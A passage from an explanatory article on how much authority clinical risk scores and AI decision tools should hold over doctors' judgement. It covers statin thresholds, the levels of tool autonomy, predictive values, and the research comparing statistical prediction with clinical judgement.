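# Rules or Clinical Judgement: How Much Authority to Give Risk Scores and AI in Medical Decisions

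## What does it mean to use a medical tool as a rule or as advice?

A medical decision-support tool is a score, rule or AI system that uses information about a patient to estimate risk or recommend a test or treatment. Doctors use these tools to decide, for instance, who should take a drug to prevent heart disease and whose injured ankle needs an X-ray. A health service that adopts one must decide how much authority its output has when a clinician disagrees.

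Suppose a family doctor in England sees a man of 52 who gave up smoking a month ago. She enters his details into QRISK3, a formula that estimates a person's chance of cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, within ten years. The result is 8%. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, recommends offering a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) to people who score 10% or more. The doctor suspects that the score is too low for this man and wants to prescribe a statin anyway.

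The guideline allows her to. NICE asks clinicians not to rule out the drug merely because the score is under 10% if the patient has an informed preference for it or there is concern that the score underestimates the risk. It lists people who have recently stopped smoking among those whose risk the tools may underestimate. This is advisory use, in which the clinician sees the output but can decide otherwise. A decision that departs from the tool's recommendation is called an override. A health service could instead make the 10% line a fixed rule. The output would then settle the decision, and the man would go home without a prescription. The doctor may know something the formula leaves out, which is a reason to allow overrides. But formulas often predict better than experts do, which makes it doubtful that her exceptions improve on the score.

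### Kinds of tool

*Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a literature review, lists twelve other terms that writers use interchangeably with "clinical prediction rule". Looking at a tool's inputs and outputs is therefore more useful than relying on its name.

A risk score is a formula that combines facts about a patient into an estimate of how likely an outcome is. The simplest ones add up points. The Centor score for sore throat, for example, gives a point each for findings such as fever and swollen, tender glands, and a higher total means a higher chance of a streptococcal infection. A decision rule gives a yes or no answer instead of a number. The Ottawa Ankle Rules call for an X-ray if the patient has bone tenderness in certain places or cannot take four steps. Machine-learning predictions also come from a formula, but a computer has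 fitted it to past records, and it may have too many terms to work through by hand. An image reader takes in the pixels of a scan or photograph. A language model takes in free text and answers in prose, so a single reply can mix a diagnosis, a plan and several caveats.

A points score or decision rule always returns the same output for the same input. A machine-learning model or image reader usually does too, as long as its software has not changed. The inputs can still vary, because two doctors may press the same ankle and disagree about whether it hurts, and a second photograph of the same eye is a new input.

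Language models, by contrast, can answer the same prompt differently each time, because they usually build a reply by drawing each fragment of text at random from a set of likely ones. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not remove all the variation. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives the reasons for models that run in the cloud: parallel processors round their sums slightly differently from run to run, requests go to different hardware, and one changed fragment early in a reply alters everything after it. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) found no commercial deployment that returned the same output for every repeated prompt, though the task was to assess documents about devices and involved no patients. Clinical recommendations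 seem steadier than the wording around them. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which put each case to each model ten times, 11 of 12 models gave an unchanging recommendation in at least half of the cases, and changes in the rest were occasional. Occasional changes may be acceptable in advice, but they are a defect in a fixed rule, because two identical patients could receive different treatment without anyone having decided that they should.

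### Degrees of authority

Between a rule and a piece of advice lie several intermediate arrangements. The table applies five of them to the man who scores 8%.

| Degree of authority | What the doctor must do to prescribe the statin |
|---|---|
| Information on request | Nothing; she sees the score only if she opens the calculator |
| Alert | Close a message pointing out that the score is below 10% |
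| Default | Change a form that opens with "no statin" already selected |
| Justified override | Record a reason, or consult a colleague, before the system releases the prescription |
| Tool acts alone | She has no part in the decision |

*Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* distinguishes three kinds of alert in electronic records: passive alerts, which prescribers can ignore; soft stops, which they can close without deciding anything; and hard stops, which they must answer before going on. Some hard stops block an order outright. Others, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, let it through after a required step such as a call to a pharmacist. If overriding a tool takes a busy doctor ten minutes, the tool has nearly the force of a rule in practice, even though the doctor is formally free to override it.

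The form of a tool's output is separate from its authority. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) calls a tool assistive if it presents only a probability and directive if it presents a recommendation. A directive tool need not be binding. For each trial, *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) recorded whether clinicians were expected to use the tool and whether they had to follow its recommendation. A hospital can, for example, require doctors to calculate a score but let them disregard it.

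The term "autonomous" also covers different degrees of authority. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that American doctors use to report their services, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a clinician accepts or rejects it, so the software is still only giving advice. At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a clinician steps in.

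A pilot in Utah shows how a tool can move along this scale. The state lets a company called Doctronic use an AI chatbot to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions or handling controlled substances. In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but the company expected to move soon to fully automated ones, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The chatbot passes requests that need more attention to a doctor. Once routine renewals go through without review, the pilot will be an example of delegation, in which each case goes either to the tool alone or to the clinician, whichever should do better.

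Leaving the clinician free to decide helps patients only if she gives the tool's output roughly the weight its accuracy warrants. Giving it too much weight is called automation bias, and giving it too little is called automation neglect. Automation bias includes failing to act because the tool raised no alarm.

### Facts, prediction and action

A medical decision has three steps: someone collects the facts, someone or something combines them into a prediction, and someone chooses what to do. Arguments about rules often fail to separate these steps. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) is about the second. Given the same data, a person can weigh them informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues, or put them through a fixed procedure such as an equation. Clinical judgement here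 means the informal method, in which the clinician weighs the case without a formula. Even the strictest formula may depend on a clinician for its facts, such as whether an ankle hurts when pressed.

Deciding how to treat a patient takes more than a prediction. Kappen and colleagues point out that a prediction model does not weigh the benefits and risks of treatment given the patient's other illnesses. A tool could therefore predict heart attacks better than any cardiologist and still not determine who should take a statin.

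The steps also help to locate a doctor's disagreement with a QRISK3 score, which can arise at any of them. She may doubt the facts, since NICE notes that the score can come out too high if someone has left fields blank. She may doubt the way the formula combines them. The data behind QRISK3 grouped many people with moderate or severe depression together with people who have schizophrenia or other psychoses, and NICE's committee concluded that the tool may underestimate risk for the second group. She may have contextual information, meaning facts about the patient that the tool does not use. Or she may accept the 8% and prescribe because the patient has heard the odds and wants the drug. Evidence that the formula predicts better than she does would count heavily against some of these overrides, but it has no bearing on the last.

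### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A tool's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% would flag 90 of them and clear 720 of the 900 others.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
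| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Cleared | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 270 people, and 90 of them are ill. The positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged patient has the disease, is therefore one in three, much lower than one might expect from either headline figure. The negative predictive value, the chance that a cleared patient is healthy, is 720 out of 730, or almost 99%.

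Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 were ill, the same tool would flag 9 of them along with 198 healthy people, so fewer than one in twenty flagged patients would have the disease. A flag from the same software can therefore be much less likely to be correct in a screening programme than in a hospital clinic, where the disease is more common.

For a tool whose output is a percentage, sensitivity and specificity depend on the decision threshold, the level of risk above which a patient gets a test or treatment. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Raising the threshold from 6% to 50% lowered its sensitivity from 98% to 76% and raised its specificity from 61% to 90%. A claim that a risk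 model "has 90% sensitivity" therefore means little unless the threshold is also given.

The invented table also depends on knowing the true state of all 1,000 patients. In ordinary care, test results exist only for the patients whom clinicians chose to test. This problem, known as selective labels, complicates comparisons between a tool and those clinicians. A tool's performance can also change with the setting. Researchers check for this through external validation, in which they try the tool on patients from places or periods other than those it was built on.

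### Where the threshold comes from

Accuracy alone cannot fix the threshold. It depends on how much good treatment does to people who need it and how much harm it does to people who do not. Call the benefit of treating an ill patient B and the harm of treating a healthy one H, measured in the same units, and let p be the patient's risk of being ill. Among many patients with that risk, a share p gains B and the remaining share, 1 − p, loses H. Treatment does more good than harm on average when

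p × B > (1 − p) × H

and rearranging gives

p > H / (H + B).

If treating an ill patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the treatment threshold is a 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, risk of illness. Of ten patients at that risk, one is ill and gains nine units from treatment, while nine are healthy and lose one unit each, so the benefit and harm cancel out. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) credit this result to Pauker and Kassirer and write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating an ill patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm.

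Wynants and colleagues apply the formula to ovarian cancer. They estimate that 95 of 100 women with undetected cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15 of 100 whose cancer is found, so detection benefits 80 in 100. Needless surgery for a benign tumour causes serious complications in about 5 of 100. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. Thresholds for other treatments can be very different. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that doctors may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, yet want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

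The formula works only if the predicted risks are calibrated, meaning that about 30 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to have the disease. It also requires a judgement about how bad each outcome is. If a patient minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the nine-to-one example assumes, their threshold is 2 / (2 + 9), or 18%. With a 12% risk, they would reasonably refuse a treatment that another patient with the same risk accepts. Official bodies also choose different thresholds. Wynants and colleagues note that American cardiology guidelines lowered the threshold for preventive treatment of cardiovascular disease in 2013 and that a later guideline from the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force raised it. A fixed rule with a single threshold therefore imposes one weighing of benefit and harm on everyone it covers, even if its predictions are good.

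### Risk is not benefit

The derivation treats B as the same for every ill patient. But some patients gain much more from a treatment than others, and those at highest risk do not always gain the most.

The benefit of a preventive treatment is the patient's risk multiplied by the fraction of that risk the treatment removes. A man with a 12% risk gains three percentage points from a drug that cuts his risk by a quarter. If the drug cuts another man's 12% risk by only a tenth, he gains 1.2 points, and a side effect worth bearing for the first man may not be worth bearing for the second. For such decisions, Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of risk it removes. If the harm is equivalent to two percentage points, a drug that removes a quarter of the risk is worth taking when the patient's risk is above 8%, and one that removes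 a tenth only when it is above 20%.

*Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, a modelling study of Chinese adults, compared two groups aged 40 to 60 for whom the two approaches disagree. The first group had a risk under 10% but a large expected gain from statins, while the second had a risk of 10% or more and a smaller expected gain. LDL cholesterol, which statins lower, averaged 4.0 millimoles per litre in the first group and 2.4 in the second. The second group had higher blood pressure, which statins are not designed to treat. The gains are model estimates and were not observed in these people, but a drug that lowers LDL can be expected to help more when LDL is high. Under a rule that reserves statins for people with a risk of 10% or more, the second group would get the drug and the first would not.

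A high score can also leave the choice of treatment open. *Personalized Prevention of Osteoradionecrosis of the Jaws*, a paper on bone death after radiotherapy, gives the example of a patient at high risk because of gum disease and smoking. The prediction does not show whether a tooth extraction, a lower radiation dose or closer monitoring would be best for him. To learn that, researchers have to compare similar patients under different treatments, ideally in a randomised trial. According to *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, most prediction models are not designed to make that comparison.

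## Do statistical rules judge patients better than clinicians do?

Researchers have compared formulas with expert judgement for about a century. Across psychology, medicine, education and criminal justice, formulas have usually predicted as well as the experts or better. But in studies of doctors diagnosing the patients in front of them, rules have rarely done better than the doctors. A health service that relied on only one of these groups of studies would either require its doctors to follow rules too readily or dismiss its tools too quickly, so it matters why their results differ.

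### The general finding

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of the debate in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether experts who informally weigh the facts about a person make better forecasts than a statistical formula. Meehl scored one of the roughly 20 studies then available in the clinicians' favour. According to Grove and Meehl, that study contained a statistical error, and once it is corrected, the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in every study.

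In one of these early studies, published in 1941, Wittman presented a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings drawn from the patient's history and a psychiatric examination, some as impressionistic as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Wittman chose the weights by judgement, guided by earlier research. The scale correctly predicted the outcome category for about 81% of the 343 patients, compared with about 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists. The comparison probably favoured the psychiatrists, since hospital staff also judged how well each patient had done. The scale still relied on the psychiatric examination for its ratings, so its advantage came from how it combined them.

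In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation at predicting students' first-year grades. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. Even with this extra information, they predicted women's grades only about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

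Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion in a later review, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Grove, Zald and colleagues then pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They counted a study as a clear win if the difference in accuracy was at least as large as the gap between 60% and 50% correct predictions. By that standard, 64 studies (47%) favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. Other ways of analysing the same data lower the formula's share of clear wins to as little as 33%.

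The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and medical doctors were not over-represented among them. Grove and Meehl had hoped the exceptions would reveal a field in which clinicians do better, but attributed them to chance and to the extra information that clinicians had in most of the 136 studies. No study gave the formula more information than the clinician. Years of training and experience made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with the formula.

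*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. It took 92 comparisons between clinicians and statistical methods from 67 studies. In the 48 comparisons from the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate on average, but clinicians were more accurate in 10% of those comparisons.

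### Why formulas predict well

A clinician who weighs the same findings on two different days may reach two different answers. A formula will not. Psychologists use the lens-model equation to work out how much accuracy this inconsistency costs. Suppose a doctor reads a stack of patient files and estimates how severe each illness will become, and researchers later compare her estimates with what happened. Her accuracy is the correlation between the two, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give the equation in this form:

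accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Each term on the right is also a correlation. In the table, a "weighted sum" means a formula that multiplies each finding in the file by a fixed number and adds the results.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Re | How well the best weighted sum of the findings matches the outcomes | 0.8 |
| Rs | How well a weighted sum of the findings reproduces the doctor's own estimates | 0.7 |
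| G | How well the weighted sum that fits the outcomes agrees with the one that fits the doctor | 0.9 |
| C | Whether the part of her estimates that no weighted sum explains matches the part of the outcomes that no weighted sum explains | 0 |

This doctor has a good idea of which findings matter (G is 0.9) but applies it inconsistently (Rs is only 0.7). Because C is zero, the second term of the equation is also zero, and her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50.

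The weighted sum that best reproduces her estimates, which psychologists call a bootstrapping model, would be more accurate than she is. It uses only her habits but applies them identically every time, so Rs rises to 1 and accuracy becomes 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A formula fitted to the outcomes themselves would do better still, at 0.80.

The doctor can make up the gap only through C. Her Rs may be low not from carelessness but because she departs from her usual weighting when she notices a telling combination of findings, or something the formula does not include. If those departures are well founded, C is positive. To reach 0.72 she needs another 0.216 from the second half of the equation. The two square roots are 0.6 and about 0.71, and their product is about 0.43, so C would have to be 0.216 / 0.43, or about 0.50, which is a demanding standard. If C were 0.2, she would reach only 0.59.

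Kaufmann and Wittmann collected 52 real judgement tasks to see how much such copies improve accuracy in practice. The copy was more accurate than the person in 42 of them, but the average gain in correlation was only 0.07, a third of the gain in the worked example. In the 14 tasks they classed as medical, the average gain was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.12).

The medical figure covers less patient care than its label suggests, because nine of the 14 tasks asked people to judge intelligence, personality or mental disturbance, mostly from psychological tests such as inkblots. The other five concerned coronary artery disease, heart failure, Hodgkin's disease, the circulation of intensive care patients and the prescribing of antidepressants. In those five, the difference between copy and clinician ranged from −0.05 to 0.08, which is close to zero. On a smaller set of medical tasks,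 the estimated gain without measurement error and similar flaws in the data was 0.35. A correction that large depends heavily on its assumptions, and clinicians have to work with measurements as they are.

Crude formulas can still predict well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes replaced carefully fitted weights with equal ones, and even with random ones that had the correct sign (positive or negative). The resulting formulas still tended to predict better than the experts.

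A small calculation shows why. Suppose three findings are measured on the same scale, each raises the risk, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. One score gives them weights of 3, 2 and 1, and another weights them equally. Across patients the two scores have a correlation of 0.97, so they rank people in nearly the same order. Choosing the right findings matters much more than choosing the right weights. Weights still make some difference, since Grove and Meehl report that fitted weights gave the best results in their 136 studies and that plain sums of raw scores did less well.

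This helps explain why points scores such as Centor's can work at the bedside. It also helps show that clinicians usually know which findings matter but have difficulty weighing them consistently from one patient to the next.

### Is the result true by definition?

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts the evidence but argues that the terms of the comparison nearly guaranteed that statistical rules would win. Meehl's question applies to predictions that have a few possible outcomes, use machine-readable data and are scored by their average success. Recht shows that the best possible prediction under those conditions is always a statistical one.

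The proof groups patients whose recorded data are identical. Suppose 20 of 100 such patients have a disease. Each forecast is scored by its squared distance from the truth, with disease counted as 1 and no disease as 0, so lower scores are better. Forecasting a 20% risk for every patient gives an average score of 0.16. A doctor who follows her hunches and forecasts 10% for half the patients and 30% for the other half averages 0.17 if her hunches are unrelated to who is ill. No set of forecasts based only on the recorded data can score better than 0.16, because those data are the same for every patient in the group. The same reasoning applies to other ways of scoring. Once the scoring method is chosen, the best forecast for a group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in it.

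The proof supports the formula less than it first appears to. The unbeatable forecast uses the true rate in the group, which nobody knows until the outcomes are in. A real formula has to estimate that rate from earlier patients and can get it wrong. The proof also assumes that the doctor has only the recorded data. If she has noticed something the record leaves out, and the two halves into which she splits the group really do have risks of 10% and 30%, her score is 0.15, better than the formula's. Contextual information can therefore help a doctor beat the formula without contradicting the proof.

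For the same reason, the proof cannot explain the experimental results, which are a finding about people. In most of Grove's 136 studies, the clinicians had extra information they could have benefited from, but they still seldom did better than the rules.

Meehl considered the case in which a person knows something that the statistics leave out. In his example, a table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. Meehl accepted this but replied that researchers can track such exceptions too, by checking how often a clinician is right when she says that a patient is different. If her exceptions are less accurate than the table, she should stop making them.

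Recht also objects to judging by averages. He writes that the people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average. An older form of this objection is that each patient is unique, so population frequencies do not apply to any one person. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered in 1952 that if patients were unique in that sense, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too. A patient who knows only how often each of two forecasters is right also has good reason to prefer the more accurate one.

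The objection is stronger when it concerns what the score leaves out. Recht points out that doctors often consider benefits that no one has built into the evaluation. The average accuracy of predictions doesn't measure the benefit of sparing a frightened patient a test she did not want. Meehl's question also has restrictive conditions. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and much of medicine is open-ended until someone works out which diseases to consider. Recht's argument therefore supports formulas for questions such as "will this patient have a stroke within ten years?" but has little bearing on "what is wrong with this patient?"

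### Comparisons made in medicine

Diagnostic rules fall between those two questions. They estimate whether a patient has a disease that a doctor already suspects. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that applied both a rule and a doctor's judgement to the same patients, then established which patients had the disease. The studies covered 13 conditions, most often blood clots in the lungs or legs. Every rule was derived statistically, and every comparison tested the rule on patients other than those used to develop it.

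The reviewers used two measures. One was the share of all patients whom the rule or doctor cleared, since these people could avoid further tests or treatment. The other was the share of cleared patients who had the disease. A good method clears many patients, few of whom have the disease. The rule did not do better than the doctor on both measures in any of the 46 comparisons. The table regroups the reviewers' counts to show how often the rule or the doctor did better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

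| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Rule better on one measure and level on the other | 9 |
| No clear difference on either | 17 |
| Rule better on one measure, doctor on the other | 4 |
| Doctor better on one or both and worse on neither | 16 |

This is far from the 64 to 8 in Grove's collection, but the most common result was no clear difference, so it does not show a decisive advantage for clinicians either.

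In five of the comparisons, the doctor had already seen the rule's result and could depart from it, and the results were again mixed. Among 1,002 patients with a suspected leg clot in general practice, the rule alone cleared 50% and the doctors cleared 21%, and 1.4% of each cleared group had a clot. The doctors' caution led to many more tests without making patients measurably safer. Among 830 patients with suspected appendicitis, however, surgeons who had seen a score operated on every patient with the disease, while the score alone would have missed one in ten of them.

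Schriger, Elder and Cooper came to a similar conclusion in a later review limited to emergency medicine, *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment, and Are Seldom Superior* (2017). They found 21 comparisons between a decision aid and physicians' judgement, and the aid was better in 2.

Justin Morgenstern, an emergency physician who writes the medical blog First10EM, argues that doctors should not be expected to use a decision rule until it has been shown to improve on their judgement, and that most rules have never been tested this way. Even an accurate rule can make care worse if the doctors were already more accurate.

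One reply is that an average over all doctors hides a rule's benefit to the doctors it is meant for. An experienced specialist may gain nothing from a score that would save a new trainee from a serious mistake. Kaufmann and Wittmann's data partly support this. Across all fields, replacing novices with a formula copied from their judgements raised the correlation by 0.12, compared with 0.03 for experts. But most of those novices were students forecasting things like share prices or marathon times. In the only medical task with novices, five students estimated IQ from inkblot tests, and they did better than the formulas copied from them.

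The diagnostic studies could have settled this, but most did not examine it, and about half of those that Sanders and colleagues reviewed did not report how experienced the doctors were. Grove and Meehl also found that experience makes little difference, which counts against the reply. The reply is still plausible, particularly for doctors facing a disease they rarely see, but there is little evidence for it.

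### Why the two literatures disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how reviewers count draws. Grove and Meehl argue that a draw should go to the formula, because using a formula generally costs less than paying an expert. Counting draws this way would give the rules in the diagnostic review 26 of the 46 comparisons. But the cost argument applies better to a parole board than to an emergency department, where a doctor has to see the patient anyway and the score adds work.

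Reviewers also differ over what counts as a draw. In one study of 310 adults with a sore throat, by Cebul and Poses (1986), 15 had a streptococcal infection. The doctors would have treated 8 of the 15. A rule based on the Centor score would have led to treatment for all 15, while withholding it from nearly as many patients overall as the doctors would have. Sanders and colleagues class the rule and the doctors as similar, because with so few infections their statistical test could not exclude chance. Grove and his co-authors count the study as a win for the rule, because they looked at the size of the difference and not at its statistical significance. Small studies therefore tend to count as draws in Sanders's diagnostic review and as wins for one side or the other in Grove's general review.

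Sanders and colleagues' explanation is that rules and doctors often use different thresholds. The designers of a rule may set a low threshold so that it misses almost nobody who is sick, but many healthy people then get tested. A doctor's threshold is implicit and varies between doctors. A rule and a doctor can therefore seem to perform differently even if they are equally good at telling the sick from the healthy.

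The reviewers consider this a probable cause but did not formally test it. Two of the studies they reviewed come close to a test. Both compared doctors with the Wells score for a clot in the lung, using two different cut-offs for the score.

| Study and method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabrhel and colleagues (2005), 607 patients: doctors | 54% | 76% | 73% |
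| Score under 2 | 79% | 57% | 54% |
| Score of 4 or less | 59% | 78% | 74% |
| Carrier and colleagues (2006), 413 patients: doctors | 86% | 38% | 34% |
| Score of 2 or less | 95% | 19% | 17% |
| Score of 4 or less | 83% | 41% | 36% |

At the lower cut-off, the score seems to miss fewer clots than the doctors do but to lead to more needless scans. At the higher one, it performs almost the same as they do. In cases like these, no one can say whether the rule or the doctor is better until someone has decided how many needless scans are acceptable to avoid one missed clot. A hospital that dislikes the rule's results can move the cut-off without giving doctors more freedom to override the rule.

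Different thresholds cannot explain every gap between doctors and scores. Moving a cut-off to raise sensitivity lowers specificity, and vice versa, so it cannot make a method worse on one without making it better on the other. In a study of 1,038 emergency patients by Penaloza and colleagues (2013), doctors and the revised Geneva score, another score for lung clots, had almost the same sensitivity (90% and 89%), but the doctors' specificity was 58% and the score's was 33%. Wang and colleagues (2013) found that doctors had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity in diagnosing leg clots. The doctors there must have been using information that the score lacked, or using the same information better.

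Studies comparing rules with clinicians differ in whether the clinician saw the patient. Most of the judgements in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection came from written profiles, which gave the reader the same numbers as the formula but nothing a doctor would notice at the bedside, such as how breathless the patient looked. In the diagnostic studies, doctors usually saw the patient. They also gathered many of the facts that went into the rule, and sometimes the rule included their opinion. The Wells score, for example, adds points if the doctor thinks that no other diagnosis is more likely than a clot. In Kabrhel's study, the "doctors' judgement" in the table was their answer to that single question, so it was being compared with a formula that already included it.

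In 33 of the 46 comparisons, doctors also had the help of a structured form, which they filled in about the patient before or while making their judgement. Earlier research on appendicitis suggests that such forms improve diagnosis by themselves. If so, the studies overstate how well doctors do in ordinary practice. In the eight comparisons where doctors had neither a form nor the rule's result, the rules did better in two, doctors did better in two, and four were level. The rules did better against doctors here than in the rest of the review, but eight comparisons across seven conditions are too few to separate the effect of the form from other differences. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to judge with or without a form.

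Taking part in a study may also have changed how doctors judged. In a study of ankle injuries by Glas and colleagues (2002), doctors said that 62% of patients did not need an X-ray, compared with only 24% under the Ottawa rules, so following the rules would have meant more X-rays. But the doctors probably knew that every patient would be X-rayed anyway, so they risked nothing by saying an X-ray was unnecessary. In a randomised trial in France, where doctors' decisions determined who was X-rayed, doctors using the rules X-rayed fewer patients (79%) than doctors without them (99.6%).

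Other flaws favoured the rule. Researchers often calculated the rule's result afterwards from the records, and in most of these studies the reviewers could not tell whether the researchers already knew who was ill. The reviewers judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Selective labels were one problem, because in many of the studies of clots the doctor's judgement or the rule's result influenced which tests a patient received.

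Emergency doctors may have had more chance to become good at the predictions in these studies because they get quick feedback. An emergency doctor who suspects a fracture sees the X-ray within the hour. A psychiatrist who predicts that a patient will become violent, or a counsellor who predicts a student's grades, may never learn the result, which makes it hard to correct their judgement. But emergency doctors' feedback is incomplete, because they learn about the patients they send for a scan and often hear nothing more of those they send home. Missed diagnoses are therefore the mistakes they are least likely to discover.

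None of these reviews tests this explanation. Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which people received feedback or had a chance to learn, reasoning that decision-makers seldom get feedback in real life. The exclusion may be fair for much of their material, but it means their results cannot show how a formula would compare with clinicians who find out how their patients fared.

**Prognosis and diagnosis.** Formulas' early successes were mostly in predicting who would recover after electroshock, break parole or do well at college. The diagnostic review concerned diseases that were already present. Clinicians might reasonably do better at diagnosis, because a careful examination can reveal a broken bone but not an event five years away. If so, the evidence from emergency departments would give little support to a doctor who doubts a ten-year risk score such as QRISK3.

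The support for this is mixed. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that the advantage of statistical methods varied with the type of prediction, but they looked only at mental health. Grove's collection included both diagnoses and forecasts, and the studies in which clinicians did better were not concentrated in either. Sanders and colleagues excluded prognosis. A direct test would have the same doctors diagnose a group of patients and forecast their outcomes, and would compare the doctors with a rule at each task.

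## When doctors depart from a rule, are patients better off?

The broken leg in Meehl's example is a good reason to ignore the table of cinema visits because it is easy to check, almost certain to keep the professor at home, and too rare for anyone to have built into the table. Similarly, a doctor should overrule a score that supports giving a blood-thinning drug to a man who had a brain haemorrhage last week.

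Most overrides rest on weaker grounds, such as an impression that the patient looks well or will not take the pills. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in their 1989 review that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. They described a study by Leli and Filskov in which a formula that used intelligence test results to detect progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% unaided and in 75% when they also had the formula's answer, so they would have done better to accept that answer every time.

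In *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (2012), the psychiatrist Daniel Luchins defends clinicians by appealing to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully put into words. Most people can recognise a friend's face but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it. A doctor may likewise be right that a patient is seriously ill without being able to name the sign that alarmed her. If so, a hospital that accepts only overrides with a stated reason will lose some of what its doctors know. But a mistaken hunch can feel just like tacit knowledge. To tell them apart, someone has to check the doctor's exceptions against what happened to the patients, as Meehl proposed.

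The economist Charles Manski argues in VoxEU's *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement* that many people believe patients do best when doctors adhere to guidelines, but that no welfare analysis supports this belief. Such an analysis would compare how patients fare when doctors adhere to a guideline and when they decide for themselves. Guidelines usually take account of only a few facts about a patient, and a doctor can observe many more. A doctor who used all of them correctly could never do worse on average than a rule that used only some of them. But doctors make mistakes with the extra facts, so adherence helps only if those mistakes harm patients more than the rule's omissions do. Guideline writers can make mistakes too. Manski (2017), in *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty*, criticises some of the research methods behind evidence-based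 medicine as well as clinicians' judgement.

### Why overrides are hard to grade

Selective labels make it hard to judge a doctor's exceptions by their outcomes, because test results exist only for the patients she chose to test. Suppose a tool recommends a heart test for 100 patients. The doctor tests 60 and sends the other 40 home because they look well to her. Of the 60, 18 (30%) have a blocked artery. A researcher who assumes the other 40 had the same risk will conclude that she missed 12 blockages. If she was right that their risk was lower, she may have missed only two. The test results would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which number is correct.

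The problem also affects the tool if its developers trained it only on patients who had the test. It has then learned the risk of people whom doctors thought worth testing, so it will tend to overestimate the risk of people with similar records who looked well enough to send home.

Overrides in the other direction are easier to judge, because when a doctor tests someone the tool would have cleared, the result shows whether the patient had the disease. A hospital can therefore count its doctors' needless tests much more reliably than their missed diagnoses.

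Decisions to treat or not to treat are harder to judge, because treatment changes the outcome. If a doctor overrides a score to prescribe a drug and the patient never has a stroke, the drug may have prevented one, or the patient might not have had one without it.

### Testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) tried to overcome the problem of selective labels in emergency care. They studied how doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack, which they define as a new blockage in the coronary arteries. Their data covered 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They excluded patients who were 80 or over or had a poor prognosis, such as those with advanced cancer.

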